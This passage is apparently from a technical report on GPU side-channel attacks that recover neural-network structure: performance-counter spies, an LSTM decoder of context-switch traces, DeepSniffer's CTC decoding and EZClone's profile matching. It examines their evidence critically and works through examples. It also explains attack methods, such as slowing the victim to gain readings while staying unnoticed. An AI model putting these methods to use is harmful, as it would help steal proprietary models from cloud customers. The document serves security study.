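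The researchers' feature selection may also have raised the scores slightly. They don't mention repeating the selection in each round of cross-validation. If they ranked the features once, using all the traces, the test traces influenced which features the classifier used. With many candidate features and about a hundred traces, some features can look useful by chance. The effect was probably small, because contention should affect the selected counters.

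The averages also don't show which sizes the classifiers confused. Under the simple cache model from the previous section, small networks should be the hardest to tell apart. With a hidden layer of 16 neurons and the K40's L2 cache, the weights of a 64-input network would displace about 3 of the spy's 1,024 lines, and those of a 128-input network about 5. With 32,768 and 65,536 inputs, the weights would displace about 754 and 953 lines. If most errors were between neighbouring sizes, the attacker could still learn roughly how large the network was from a wrong answer.

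### Which counters were most useful

Naghibijouybari and colleagues list five kinds of counter among the top-ranked features.

| Counter | Selected statistics | Why the victim would affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Writes to main memory | Skew, standard deviation, mean, kurtosis | When the victim displaces data that the spy has changed, the GPU has to write that data back to memory |
| Reads from main memory | Skew, kurtosis | The spy has to reload its displaced data |
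| Throughput of the unified cache in each SM, in bytes per second | Skew, standard deviation | The spy's loads take longer, so fewer bytes pass through the cache per second |
| Issue stalls | Skew, standard deviation | The spy's warps wait for arithmetic units and memory that the victim is using |
| L2 read and write misses | Kurtosis | The victim's weights and inputs displace the spy's data from the L2 cache |

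The researchers themselves gave the explanation for issue stalls. The explanations for the other counters follow from how caches work, but the researchers did not test them individually in this experiment.

Several of these features overlap. The GPU counts memory reads separately for two parts of the memory system, and L2 misses for four slices of the cache. Counting each part separately, and reads separately from writes, gives 20 features, the number in the journal version. If that is how the researchers counted, eight of the 20 were the kurtosis of L2 misses in different slices. These should behave very similarly, so the classifier had fewer than 20 independent clues.

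The list also contains only one mean, and no minimum, maximum or slope. One might expect a larger network simply to raise the average number of misses. A possible reason why skew and kurtosis were more useful is that they depend on how long the victim was active. Suppose a counter has one low value while the victim is idle and one high value while it is working, and let p be the share of readings that are high. Then

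skew = (1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p)) and kurtosis = 1 / (p(1 − p)) − 3.

| High readings out of 100 | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 18.1 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 0 | 1 |

Neither formula contains the low or high value itself. A larger network that keeps the GPU busy for longer therefore changes both statistics, even if it causes no more contention at any one moment. Real readings are noisier than this model assumes, but the classifier may still have mostly measured the victim's running time. In that case, a spy that only timed its own kernels might have done nearly as well. Naghibijouybari and colleagues didn't compare their neural-network classifier with one that used time alone.

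### What the test left open

This was a closed-set test, meaning every correct answer was one of the options the classifier had been trained on. A real victim's network can have any number of input neurons. Given a trace from a network with 3,000, the classifier in the invented example could only output 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096, because it has no option for "none of these". An output of 2,048 would be about a third too low, and 4,096 would be more than a third too high.

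An attacker could address this objection by training on more sizes or by using a regression model, which predicts a number directly. The victim's memory traffic grows steadily with its number of input neurons, so a network with 3,000 should produce readings between those of the two neighbouring sizes. But the researchers tested neither approach, and more closely spaced sizes would be harder to distinguish.

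The training and test traces also came from the same set-up. An attacker could reproduce part of it by buying the same type of GPU and installing the same driver. Reproducing the victim's software and the other programs sharing its GPU would be harder. A change in conditions can make an attack much less reliable, as happened with the browser attack, which used memory allocations instead of counters. In 2018 the researchers trained a classifier on full-screen windows and reported accuracies of 82% and 63% on two smaller window sizes. The 2019 version covered more window sizes, and precision fell below 10% on sizes other than full screen. The researchers didn't run a comparable test for the neural network.

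A harder problem is that the experiment varied only the number of input neurons in the victim network. One weight connects each input neuron to each hidden neuron, so a network with 2,048 inputs and 16 hidden neurons has 32,768 of these weights, as does one with 1,024 inputs and 32 hidden neurons. Both move about the same amount of weight data and do about the same number of multiplications. The classifier could treat more work as a sign of more input neurons because nothing else about the network changed. If the size of the hidden layer had varied too, the same reading could have come from several different networks, and the experiment didn't test how well they could be told apart using the counters.

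The number of input neurons is also seldom what a network's owner most needs to hide, because it usually follows from the format of the data. Anyone who knows that the digit network described earlier takes images of 28 × 28 pixels can work out that it has 784 inputs. The designer's choices are in the later layers, such as the eight filters and the 100 neurons, and the 2018 experiment didn't try to recover any of these.

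### "Internal structure" and the measured result

The spy recovered only the number of input neurons, for a network whose other layers did not change. Naghibijouybari and colleagues described this result more broadly. They wrote in the introduction to the 2018 paper that a spy can "reconstruct the internal structure of a neural network with high accuracy". The abstract of the first author's dissertation, *Security of Graphics Processing Units (GPUs) in Heterogeneous Systems*, repeats the claim in almost the same words. Most readers would take it to mean that the spy recovers the number, order and types of the layers.

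*New attacks on graphics processors endanger user privacy* (Ober, 2018), the university's press account, gave the number of neurons "in a specific layer" of a deep network as an example of what the attacker can extract. The input layer fits this description, but the wording suggests that the attacker could choose any layer. Calling the network deep also suggests that it has several hidden layers, whereas the network in LLVM's copy of the program has only one.

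Later accounts claimed more than the experiment showed. A 2020 announcement, UC Riverside's *Discovering new type of vulnerabilities affecting Graphical Processing Units*, mentions "recovering secret machine learning models on GPUs on the cloud". The experiment recovered no weights, so its results weren't enough to rebuild a working model. The researchers imagined the attack taking place in the cloud, but the accuracy figures come from a desktop card. In a later survey, *Microarchitectural Attacks in Heterogeneous Systems*, Naghibijouybari, Koruyeh and Abu-Ghazaleh also classify the 2018 attack as model extraction and write that contention depends on the input size "or other parameters" of the network. Contention very likely does depend on other parameters, but the 2018 experiment measured only the input size.

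In the 2019 journal version, the researchers report the same accuracy figures but describe the attack more cautiously, as a "proof of concept". They believe the same principles could extend to arbitrary machine-learning models, but their evidence for this was limited to the Rodinia program and the brief time-slicing observation described earlier.

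## The 2020 experiment: layers and hyperparameters from a time-shared GPU

Two years after the first attack, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2020) targeted the parts of a network it hadn't covered. *Leaky DNN* describes a spy that recovers the order and type of the victim's layers, and hyperparameters such as filter size and stride. Their system, MoSConS, relies on the context-switching penalty, so it works when processes take turns on the GPU and doesn't need MPS.

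The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) outlines the attack step by step and reports that it reconstructed well-known image-recognition networks such as ZFNet and VGG16 "with high precision". This summary is second-hand, gives no error rates, and doesn't identify the GPU, the counters or the layers that the attack confused.

### What the spy had to recover

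Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attacker and a victim who share a cloud GPU. The attacker cannot access the victim's model or code, but can run its own CUDA kernels on the GPU and profile them through CUPTI.

ZFNet and VGG16 are public designs from 2013 and 2014, and both sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

| | ZFNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 5 | 13 |
| Filter sizes | 7 × 7, 5 × 5, then 3 × 3 three times | 3 × 3 throughout |
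| Strides of the convolutions | 2, 2, then 1 three times | 1 throughout |
| Filters per layer | 96 to 384 | 64 to 512 |
| Max-pooling layers | 3 | 5 |
| Neurons in the fully connected layers | 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 | 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 |

VGG16 has 21 layers of these three types. With three options for each position, there are 3^21, or about 10 billion, possible sequences, before counting hyperparameters. The 2018 classifier chose among roughly ten network sizes and could learn each one from examples. Nobody can collect examples of 10 billion sequences, so Wei and colleagues had to decode the trace piece by piece. They also had to keep the order of the readings, which the 2018 summary statistics mostly discarded.

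Mohammadi and colleagues call the spy's data "timing traces" of the context-switching overhead. They attribute the leak partly to register contents left by the previous process, which is hard to reconcile with Gilman and Walls's finding that registers probably stay in place between turns. Displaced cache data is a more likely source. The decoding works the same way for timings and counter readings because it needs only a series of measurements that changes with the victim's work.

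### Why the sampling rate matters

Suppose the spy obtains a reading every 2 ms, and each reading reflects everything the victim has done since the previous one. A 20 ms layer usually fills nine of these intervals and parts of two others, so it produces about ten readings. A 0.5 ms layer takes up at most a quarter of an interval, so any reading it affects also covers at least 1.5 ms of other work.

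More generally, if a layer lasts d milliseconds and the interval between readings is T, the layer leaves about d/T readings. At least one of them is certain to cover that layer alone if d is 2T or more. If d lies between T and 2T, this depends on when the layer happens to start, and the probability is

(d − T) / T.

A 3 ms layer therefore has a 50% chance of getting a reading of its own.

Layers within one network can have very different running times. VGG16's second convolution performs about 1.85 billion multiplications per image, about 450 times as many as the 4.1 million in its last fully connected layer. Running times differ by less, because a fully connected layer spends more of its time waiting for weights from memory. Still, a spy that samples at a steady rate will get many readings of some layers and few or none of others.

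Wei and colleagues responded by slowing the victim down. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, the attacker runs several lightweight spy kernels at once, so each of the victim's layers runs longer and the spy can take more readings.

How much this helps depends on the GPU's scheduling. For example, an attacker might add processes to a fixed rotation with 2 ms turns, like the RTX 3090's, while slow counter reads limit the spy to one reading every 16 ms.

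| Attacker's processes | Length of one full rotation | Victim's work covered by one reading | Readings of a layer that needs 20 ms of GPU time | Time that layer takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 ms | 8 ms | 2 to 3 | 40 ms |
| 3 | 8 ms | 4 ms | 5 | 80 ms |
| 7 | 16 ms | 2 ms | 10 | 160 ms |
| 15 | 32 ms | 2 ms | 10 | 320 ms |

With seven processes, the spy gets one reading for each of the victim's turns. Eight more processes double the delay but add no detail, because the victim still completes 2 ms of work in every turn and the spy can't take readings mid-turn. Slowing the victim makes up for slow readings, but in this model it can't reveal a 0.5 ms layer, however many processes the attacker adds. Detecting shorter layers would require shorter turns.

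The slowdown also makes the attack more visible. Seven extra processes stretch a ten-hour training run to 80 hours if they stay active throughout. Someone who shares a GPU expects some delay, since even one harmless neighbour with a full workload doubles the running time, but an eightfold delay is much harder to overlook, especially for a customer who pays by the hour. But the attacker doesn't need to observe the whole run. If an iteration normally takes half a second, 20 iterations at an eighth of the speed last 80 seconds, which could pass for a temporary slowdown.

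### How an LSTM labels the readings

A single reading is often ambiguous. In the earlier cache model, the digit network's convolution and first fully connected layer caused almost the same number of misses at 28 images per batch. Their positions can distinguish them, because the convolution comes before the pooling layer and the fully connected layer comes after it.

Wei and colleagues used LSTMs to exploit this kind of context. An LSTM processes the readings one at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. At step t it receives the current readings xₜ and its own previous output hₜ₋₁. From these it calculates three gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, each with the formula

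σ(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Each gate has its own W, U and b, which the LSTM learns in training. A similar formula, with the function tanh in place of σ, produces a candidate value gₜ between −1 and 1. The LSTM then updates its memory c and its output h:

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ)

The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory remains, the input gate i sets how much of the candidate enters the memory, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory affects the output. A final step converts the output into a probability for each layer type. Real LSTMs use many memory values in parallel.

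One is enough for the digit network. Assume a second counter makes pooling easy to recognise, while the convolution and the fully connected layer produce identical readings. The invented gates below depend only on the current reading, to keep the calculation short.

| Reading | Layer running | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Convolution | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
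| 2 | Max pooling | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | Fully connected | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.81 |

The first and third readings produce the same gates and candidate, but the memory is 0 after the first and 0.81 after the third. The LSTM can learn to output "convolution" when the memory is low and "fully connected" when it is high.

Real layers may be many readings apart, so the LSTM has to retain information for that long. A forget gate of 0.9 leaves about 12% of a stored value after 20 readings, while a gate of 0.99 leaves 82%. Training can push the gate towards 1 if the older information helps the LSTM predict the right label.

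An LSTM that processes the trace in order uses only the earlier readings at each step. But an attacker who has recorded the whole trace can run a second LSTM over it in reverse and combine the two outputs to use the later readings too. For example, an ambiguous reading just before an obvious pooling layer is more likely to come from a convolutional layer than a fully connected one.

To train the LSTMs, the attacker needs traces with a correct label for every reading. It can produce them by training its own networks beside the spy and recording which layer is running at each moment.

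Some layer types should still be hard to separate. Pooling reads the data that the preceding convolution wrote, so the two layers move similar amounts. In the same cache model, with 64 images per batch, the digit network's convolution displaces 598 of the spy's 1,024 lines and the pooling layer displaces 623. Duration is a better clue, because pooling does no multiplications and finishes sooner. But the spy also takes fewer readings during a shorter layer, so it may miss pooling altogether.

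### From labelled readings to a list of layers

A sequence of labels isn't yet a list of layers. Let C stand for convolution, P for pooling and F for fully connected. If the LSTM labels eight readings

C C C C C C P F,

the attacker still has to decide whether the six Cs came from one long convolution or from several shorter ones.

This question arises throughout VGG16, where convolutions come in groups of two or three before each pooling layer. If neighbouring convolutions differ in size, the readings may change at the boundary. But the last three convolutions all apply 512 filters of 3 × 3 to a 14 × 14 × 512 input, so their readings should look the same.

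The best evidence of a boundary is then the short operation between two convolutions that replaces negative results with zero. It usually runs as its own very brief kernel. A spy that misses it can't easily tell three identical layers from one layer with three times the work. The attacker can compare the total duration with those of convolutions it has measured before, but this helps only if it has measured the right kind. The attacker therefore has a strong reason to slow the victim down, since that makes these brief operations easier to catch.

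### Using the repetition of training

Training gives the attacker many chances to observe the same layers, because every iteration runs them on inputs of the same size. The ImageNet training set used for ZFNet and VGG16 has about 1.28 million images, so one pass through it takes about 5,000 iterations at 256 images per batch.

The attacker can use this repetition by splitting the trace into iterations and comparing them. A new iteration starts where the pattern of readings begins again. The attacker can also check the layer order within each iteration, because the backward pass goes through the layers in reverse. If the forward pass appears to be C P C P F, the backward pass should be F P C P C. Mohammadi and colleagues don't list splitting or voting among the steps of the 2020 attack, but both are natural ways to use repeated measurements.

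In this invented example, the correct labels for eight readings are C C P C C P F F. The LSTM labels them in five iterations, and the attacker takes the most common label at each position.

| Iteration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | C | C | P | C | C | C | F | F |
| Second | C | C | P | C | C | P | F | F |
| Third | C | P | P | C | C | P | F | C |
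| Fourth | C | C | C | C | C | P | F | F |
| Fifth | F | C | P | C | C | P | F | F |
| Vote | C | C | P | C | C | P | F | F |

Only the second iteration has no errors. The other four contain five errors in total, each in a different position, so the vote removes them all.

The benefit is greatest for whole sequences, where one wrong label makes the entire sequence wrong. The next table shows the probability that more than half of the iterations give the right answer, assuming that an LSTM labels each layer correctly 80% of the time and that its errors are independent.

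| Iterations combined | One layer correct | All 21 layers of VGG16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 94% | 29% |
| 11 | 99% | 78% |

An attacker can score well on single layers but poorly on whole networks. At 94% per layer, the attacker still gets more than two out of three complete sequences wrong.

Errors are unlikely to be independent across iterations. If the LSTM regularly mistakes a certain pooling layer for a convolution, it will do so in most iterations, and voting won't correct the mistake. Voting does correct errors caused by temporary disturbances, such as a third process that is active during one iteration but not the next, but it can't recover a layer that is too short to dominate any reading.

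The attacker also has to align the label sequences from different iterations before voting. If the spy misses the second reading of an iteration, every later label moves one place to the left. The correct sequence then becomes C P C C P F F, which differs from the original in positions 2, 3, 5 and 6 even though the LSTM has labelled every remaining reading correctly. One possible alignment method is the time warping that Naghibijouybari and colleagues tried on browser traces in 2018.

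### Inferring the hyperparameters

After identifying a layer as a convolution, the attacker still needs the filter size, the number of filters and the stride. For a fully connected layer, the attacker needs the number of neurons. Mohammadi and colleagues report that Wei and colleagues trained separate LSTMs for these hyperparameters.

Different layer settings can produce nearly the same amount of work. One of VGG16's middle layers takes a 56 × 56 × 256 input and applies 256 filters of 3 × 3, with padding that keeps the output at 56 × 56. The table omits biases and compares this layer with an invented one that has fewer but larger filters.

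| | 256 filters of 3 × 3 | 92 filters of 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 589,824 | 588,800 |
| Multiplications per image | 1,849,688,064 | 1,846,476,800 |
| Output values per image | 802,816 | 288,512 |

The numbers of weights and multiplications differ by less than 0.2%, so an attacker who knew only these could hardly tell the layers apart. But the output of the 3 × 3 layer is 2.8 times as large. The victim must write this output to memory, and the next layer must read it. The readings from the next layer therefore contain information about this one, and an LSTM that processes neighbouring readings can use it. The stride also affects later readings, since a larger stride shrinks the input of every layer that follows.

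Batch size adds another unknown. A convolution with 64 filters and 128 images per batch writes as many values as one with 128 filters and 64 images, if the outputs are otherwise the same size. The attacker can separate these cases by looking at the whole network. Changing the batch size scales every layer's inputs and outputs without changing the number of weights, whereas changing the number of filters in one layer mainly affects that layer and the next.

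A classifier avoids some of the difficulty by choosing only among settings that designers commonly use. Its options for the number of filters might be 64, 128, 256 and 512. This makes a correct answer more likely for a conventional network, but the classifier would always be wrong about a layer with an unusual setting, such as 92 filters. The test is closed-set for each hyperparameter, meaning that the true value is always one of the options, even if the network as a whole is new to the classifier.

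### Correcting the sequence with design rules

The last step corrects layer sequences that a designer would be unlikely to choose. Mohammadi and colleagues give the example that convolutions typically precede pooling layers. Other rules suit conventional image networks equally well, such as that two pooling layers rarely appear in a row and that convolutions rarely come after the fully connected layers.

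One way to apply such a rule is to find the most probable sequence that follows it. Suppose an LSTM gives these probabilities for four consecutive layers.

| Position | Convolution | Pooling | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Choosing the most likely type in each position gives C P P F, with a combined probability of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.243. If the attacker rules out consecutive pooling layers, the best remaining sequence is C P C F, at 0.194, ahead of C C P F, at 0.122. The correction changes the third label, which the LSTM predicted with the lowest confidence.

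The rule guarantees a plausible sequence but not a correct one. If the real network was C C P F, the attacker has only swapped one wrong answer for a more convincing one. If the designer did put two pooling layers in a row, the LSTM's prediction was right and the correction introduced the error. Design rules therefore raise accuracy on conventional networks but lower it on unusual ones. This is a serious drawback for an attack meant to uncover trade secrets, because unusual designs are the most worth stealing.

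### How strong the evidence is

VGG16 is a demanding test of whether an attack can recover a long sequence of layers, but a poor test of whether it can recover filter sizes and strides, because all 13 of its convolutions use 3 × 3 filters with a stride of 1. Three of ZFNet's five convolutions do too, so an attacker who ignored the readings and always guessed these values would be right for 16 of the 18 convolutions, or 89%. The three fully connected layers also have the same numbers of neurons in both networks, so someone who knew ZFNet could fill in VGG16's without measuring anything. Accuracy figures for these hyperparameters mean little unless they are compared with such guesses.

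Both networks are well known, which raises another doubt. If a victim uses a published design, the attacker only has to recognise it, without working out every layer. *EZClone* (2023) takes this simpler approach, predicting a network's architecture from GPU measurements added up over time instead of from a time series. Decoding one layer at a time is worth the extra effort mainly for unpublished networks, so a convincing test would use designs unlike any the attacker trained on.

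Yan and colleagues measured the success of their attack on CPU caches by how far it reduced the number of possible network structures. Mohammadi and colleagues report that it cut the number for VGG-16 from 5.4 × 10^12 to 16, few enough for an attacker to train them all and keep the best. This measure is more informative than "high precision", from which an attacker can't tell how many candidates remain or whether the mistakes fall on layers that matter. The CPU attack also recovered shortcut connections, through which a layer's output skips ahead to a later layer. In a GPU counter trace, a shortcut may appear only as a brief addition where the two paths meet, and the readings don't directly show where the skipped data came from.

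Computer Architecture Today, a blog of the professional society ACM SIGARCH, lists GPU context switching among the channels attackers have used to recover model architectures. Researchers therefore include the result in descriptions of the field, but such a mention is not an independent replication.

### What the attacker needs beforehand

As in 2018, the attacker has to profile under conditions similar to the victim's, and which GPU is used matters a great deal. In the cache model, at 64 images per batch, the digit network's convolution displaces 598 of the spy's cache lines on the K40 but would displace only about 27 in the H100's much larger cache. Readings from one card would therefore be unlike anything in the training data of an LSTM trained on the other.

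The attack also depends on the victim's software. GPU libraries can compute the same convolution in several ways and choose among them based on its dimensions and the hardware. Some compilers also merge a convolution with the operation after it into a single kernel, which removes one of the boundaries the attacker is looking for. The attacker can't see the victim's code, so they have to guess the software version and settings.

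The general approach carries over to other hardware if the attacker builds a new profile. Three of the five researchers behind the 2020 attack later worked on one against FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure. In *Stealing Neural Network Structure through Remote FPGA Side-channel Analysis*, Zhang, Yasaei and colleagues recovered layers and hyperparameters from power measurements made remotely on a cloud FPGA, rather than from performance counters.

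Attacking a trained network in use would be harder than attacking it during training, because answering a request takes only the forward pass, roughly a third of the arithmetic in a training iteration. The attacker gets fewer readings and can't use the backward pass as a check. If the network answers only once, the attacker also can't take a vote across predictions from several passes, and an LSTM that labels 80% of layers correctly would almost never get every layer of VGG16 right. A busy server repeats the forward pass for every request, so the attacker could combine several passes, but the batch size may change from one to the next.

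Mohammadi and colleagues write that side-channel research has focused on convolutional networks and left transformers, the design behind current language models, "largely unexplored". Rules about convolution and pooling don't apply to transformers, which consist mostly of near-identical blocks, each with several matrix multiplications. The main difficulty with them is counting repeated layers whose readings look the same, a problem that already arises with VGG16's last three convolutions.

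## Decoding measurements of the victim's own kernels

In some attacks that researchers group with the spy's, the attacker measures the victim's kernels directly. *EZClone*, for example, lists such attacks in the same comparison table as the 2018 and 2020 attacks. Direct measurement gives the attacker much better data than the spy has. Each kernel has its own record, with its duration and memory traffic, so the attacker doesn't have to infer from cache misses when one operation ended and the next began.

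| Attacker | What the attacker observes | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Spy on a shared GPU | Counts for the spy's own kernels | An ordinary account on the victim's machine and readable counters |
| User of a profiler, kernel by kernel | Name, duration and memory traffic of each victim kernel, in order | The ability to run the victim's program under the profiler |
| User of a profiler, aggregate | Totals for each kernel name, without the order | The same |
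| Eavesdropper on electromagnetic signals | Duration and memory traffic of each victim kernel | A receiver close to the machine |
| Eavesdropper on the buses | Duration, memory traffic and memory addresses | Probes on the wiring inside the machine |

The buses in the last row connect the GPU to its memory and to the CPU. Tapping them makes little sense in a cloud data centre but is plausible on a device the attacker owns, such as a car's computer. An attacker who extracts the network from one such device knows the network in every other device of the same model.

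### DeepSniffer and its records

In *DeepSniffer* (2020), Hu, Liang and colleagues designed an attack for the two eavesdroppers. The attack takes a sequence of records, one per kernel. Each record contains the kernel's duration, its read and write volumes, and the ratio of its input to its output, with the previous kernel's write volume used as the input. An attacker who sees addresses can add a fifth number, the distance back to the furthest earlier kernel whose results this one uses.

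Even records this clean don't translate directly into layers. According to *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices*, the 2019 preprint of the same work, NVIDIA's library has seven ways to compute a convolution, and a single convolution can take more than ten kernels. A typical network runs 65 to 1,500 kernels, and some look alike in every measurement. When Hu and colleagues classified each kernel from its own record alone, they got about 30% wrong.

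They therefore treated the task as speech recognition. Individual sounds are ambiguous, so a speech recogniser uses a model of the language to find the most likely sentence. Here the kernels are the sounds, the layers are the words and the network is the sentence. The vocabulary has seven layer types: convolution, fully connected, pooling, ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero), batch normalisation (which rescales values), addition and concatenation. The grammar, like the rules in the 2020 attack, is based on how people usually design networks.

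### Training without labels for every kernel

The decoder is an LSTM, as in the 2020 spy attack, but it is trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a method from speech recognition. CTC requires only the correct list of layers for each training network, so the attacker doesn't have to specify which kernels belong to which layer.

For each kernel, the LSTM gives a probability to every layer type and to a blank, which means that the kernel adds nothing to the list. CTC turns a series of labels into a list of layers by merging neighbouring repeats and then deleting the blanks. Several series can therefore produce the same list, and CTC adds up their probabilities. The training cost for a record sequence X with the correct list L* is

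cost(X) = −log P(L* | X).

Suppose three kernels come from a convolution followed by a ReLU, and the LSTM gives these invented probabilities.

| Kernel | Convolution (C) | ReLU (R) | Blank (–) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Five series reduce to the list "convolution, ReLU": C C R (0.320), C – R (0.192), C R R (0.128), – C R (0.040) and C R – (0.016). Their probabilities add up to 0.696, which gives a loss of 0.36 with natural logarithms. Training lowers the loss by raising this sum, and the LSTM may learn to produce any of the five series. This freedom is useful because a layer sometimes takes one kernel and sometimes ten. The LSTM has to output a blank between two consecutive convolutions, because CTC would otherwise merge them.

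Hu and colleagues generated 8,500 random networks, using 80% to fit the decoder and the rest to check it. They varied the number of filters, the filter sizes, the strides and the connections between layers, then tested the decoder on published networks. This is a better test than having the decoder choose from a fixed list of known networks, because it can output a sequence it has never seen. But the generator built the random networks from conventional blocks, such as a convolution followed by a ReLU and a pooling layer. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the decoder would work on designs that break these conventions.

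### Counting the errors

Because one missing layer shifts all the later ones, Hu and colleagues compared layer sequences by their edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. They divided it by the length of the true sequence:

layer error rate = edit distance(L, L*) / length of L*.

To calculate the distance, one fills in a table in which D(i, j) is the distance between the first i predicted layers and the first j true layers:

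D(i, j) = min[ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + m ],

where m is 0 if the two layers match and 1 if they don't. In this example the true sequence is convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU, pooling, and the decoder has missed the batch normalisation.

| Predicted ↓ / True → | (none) | Convolution | Batch norm. | ReLU | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Convolution | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
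| ReLU | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pooling | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The bottom right cell gives an edit distance of 1, so the error rate is 1/4, or 25%. A position-by-position comparison would count three of the four layers as wrong.

The published error rates for well-known networks are low. AlexNet and VGG19 are simple chains of layers, so Hu and colleagues decoded them without addresses. They also used addresses for the other networks.

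| Network | Layer error rate |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2.0% |
| VGG19 | 1.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 4.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 6.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8% |
| NASNet (large) | 14.4% |

The preprint has 13.2% for NASNet, and also includes 11.7% for Inception, another network with many branches.

A low error rate can still mean many mistakes in a deep network. VGG19 has about 42 layers, counting each ReLU as one, so an error rate of 1.7% is less than one error per network. ResNet-152 has 514 layers by the same count, so 6.8% is about 35 errors.

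The preprint includes the full true and predicted sequences for ResNet-34. The prediction has every convolution in the right place, and its only errors are two extra ReLUs, each just before an addition near the end. Two errors against 124 true layers is an error rate of 1.6%, but the rate given beside the sequences is 4.0%. The higher figure may be an average over several runs, but the researchers don't explain the difference.

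Context accounts for much of this accuracy. Classifying each kernel separately gave an error rate of 18% on simple chains and 50% on the most complex networks. With context, the rates were 6.5% and 10.4%. Addresses mattered less, reducing the error rate from 12% to 10% for random networks with both additions and concatenations.

### Where the measurements came from

Hu and colleagues ran the victim networks in PyTorch on a Tesla K40 and read the GPU's own performance counters (with nvprof, according to the preprint) "to emulate bus snooping", rather than tapping a bus or recording electromagnetic signals. Their error rates therefore apply to an attacker who can run a profiler on the victim. A real eavesdropper would have to reconstruct the same measurements from signals. Other researchers had demonstrated such eavesdropping separately, but the DeepSniffer experiments don't show how accurately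 an attacker could recover a network's structure from those signals.

Counters also don't record addresses. They can supply durations and data volumes, but the dependency distance must have come from another source, which the researchers don't describe.

As the random noise added to the measurements increased from 5% to 30%, the decoder's average error rate rose from 8% to 16%. This supports the paper's claim that moderate errors in the volumes don't ruin the result. But the noise changed only the values in each record, so every kernel still had its own record, in the right order.

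DeepSniffer is also less closely connected to the spy attacks than its text suggests. Hu and colleagues write that an attacker could get the kernel durations from a CUDA program running beside the victim, and they cite the 2018 spy. But the 2018 experiments didn't measure how long each victim kernel ran.

### Recovering connections and sizes

An attacker who sees memory addresses can also find how the layers connect. If one layer reads an address that an earlier layer wrote, data must have passed between them. During inference (running a trained network without changing its weights), only the values passing between layers produce this pattern, because the GPU reads the weights and the input image but doesn't rewrite them. The method needs only some of the addresses. It also finds shortcut connections, which are hard to see in a spy's trace. Without addresses, the attacker can only join the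 layers in a chain.

Hu and colleagues estimated layer sizes from the ReLU kernels. More than 98% of a ReLU's reads miss the cache, so the volume it reads from memory is almost exactly the size of its input, which is also the size of the previous layer's output. For the first convolution of ResNet-18, they estimated 803,008 values. The true number is 802,816, from 64 filters that each produce a 112 × 112 output.

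Even an exact total leaves the hyperparameters open. Sixteen outputs of 224 × 224 also contain 802,816 values, as do 256 outputs of 56 × 56. The filter size is just as uncertain. With padding P around the image, the output width from the first section becomes

⌊(W + 2P − F) / S⌋ + 1.

For an image 56 pixels wide and a stride of 1, filters of width 1, 3 and 5 all give an output 56 pixels wide if the padding is 0, 1 and 2 respectively. Hu and colleagues narrowed the choice by assuming square outputs and a stride of 1, then picked at random among the remaining settings. The stride assumption is wrong for ResNet-18's first convolution, which has a stride of 2. They acknowledge that the sizes are imprecise and consider them less important than the layer sequence.

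### The gain in adversarial attacks

To test whether an imperfect copy was still useful, the researchers built four versions of ResNet-18 from the extracted structure, each with different sizes, and trained them as substitutes for the victim. They altered 1,000 images from ten categories until the substitutes gave a chosen wrong answer, then showed the images to the victim. For comparison, they repeated the attack with substitutes from published families of networks.

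| Substitutes | Success of targeted attack |
|---|---|
| Mixed families | 14.6% |
| VGG | 18.1% |
| DenseNet | 25.5% |
| Other ResNets | 43% |
| Extracted structure | 75.9% |

The published version gives the same figures as the preprint. The range of 14.6% to 25.5% in both abstracts leaves out the 43% for other ResNets. Compared with the DenseNet substitutes, the extracted structure raises the attack's success rate by about 50 percentage points. An attacker who knew only that the victim was a ResNet would get about 17 of those points.

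Still, the remaining 33 points are a large gain, even though the substitutes had the wrong sizes. It is less clear how much the mistakes reduced the gain, because the researchers didn't try substitutes with the exact ResNet-18 structure. They also report this comparison for only one victim network, so the gain could be quite different for a VGG or an unpublished design.

### Recognising a network from totals

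The *EZClone* attack, which only has to recognise a published network, uses nvprof's aggregate mode. This mode lists each kernel name once with its number of calls and its total, average, shortest and longest running times. A classifier compares these totals with profiles of known networks and picks the best match.

The attacker has the victim's program as an executable file and runs it under the profiler. In the researchers' set-up, nvprof required administrator rights, which the attacker has on its own machine. A customer who licenses a program with a hidden network inside fits this description, but a stranger sharing a cloud GPU usually doesn't.

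The researchers profiled all 36 image networks then in PyTorch's standard collection, 50 times each. Each profile covered ten inferences on an all-zero image. They trained classifiers on three quarters of the profiles and tested them on the rest. A random forest identified the correct network for every test profile. Random guessing would be right 2.8% of the time.

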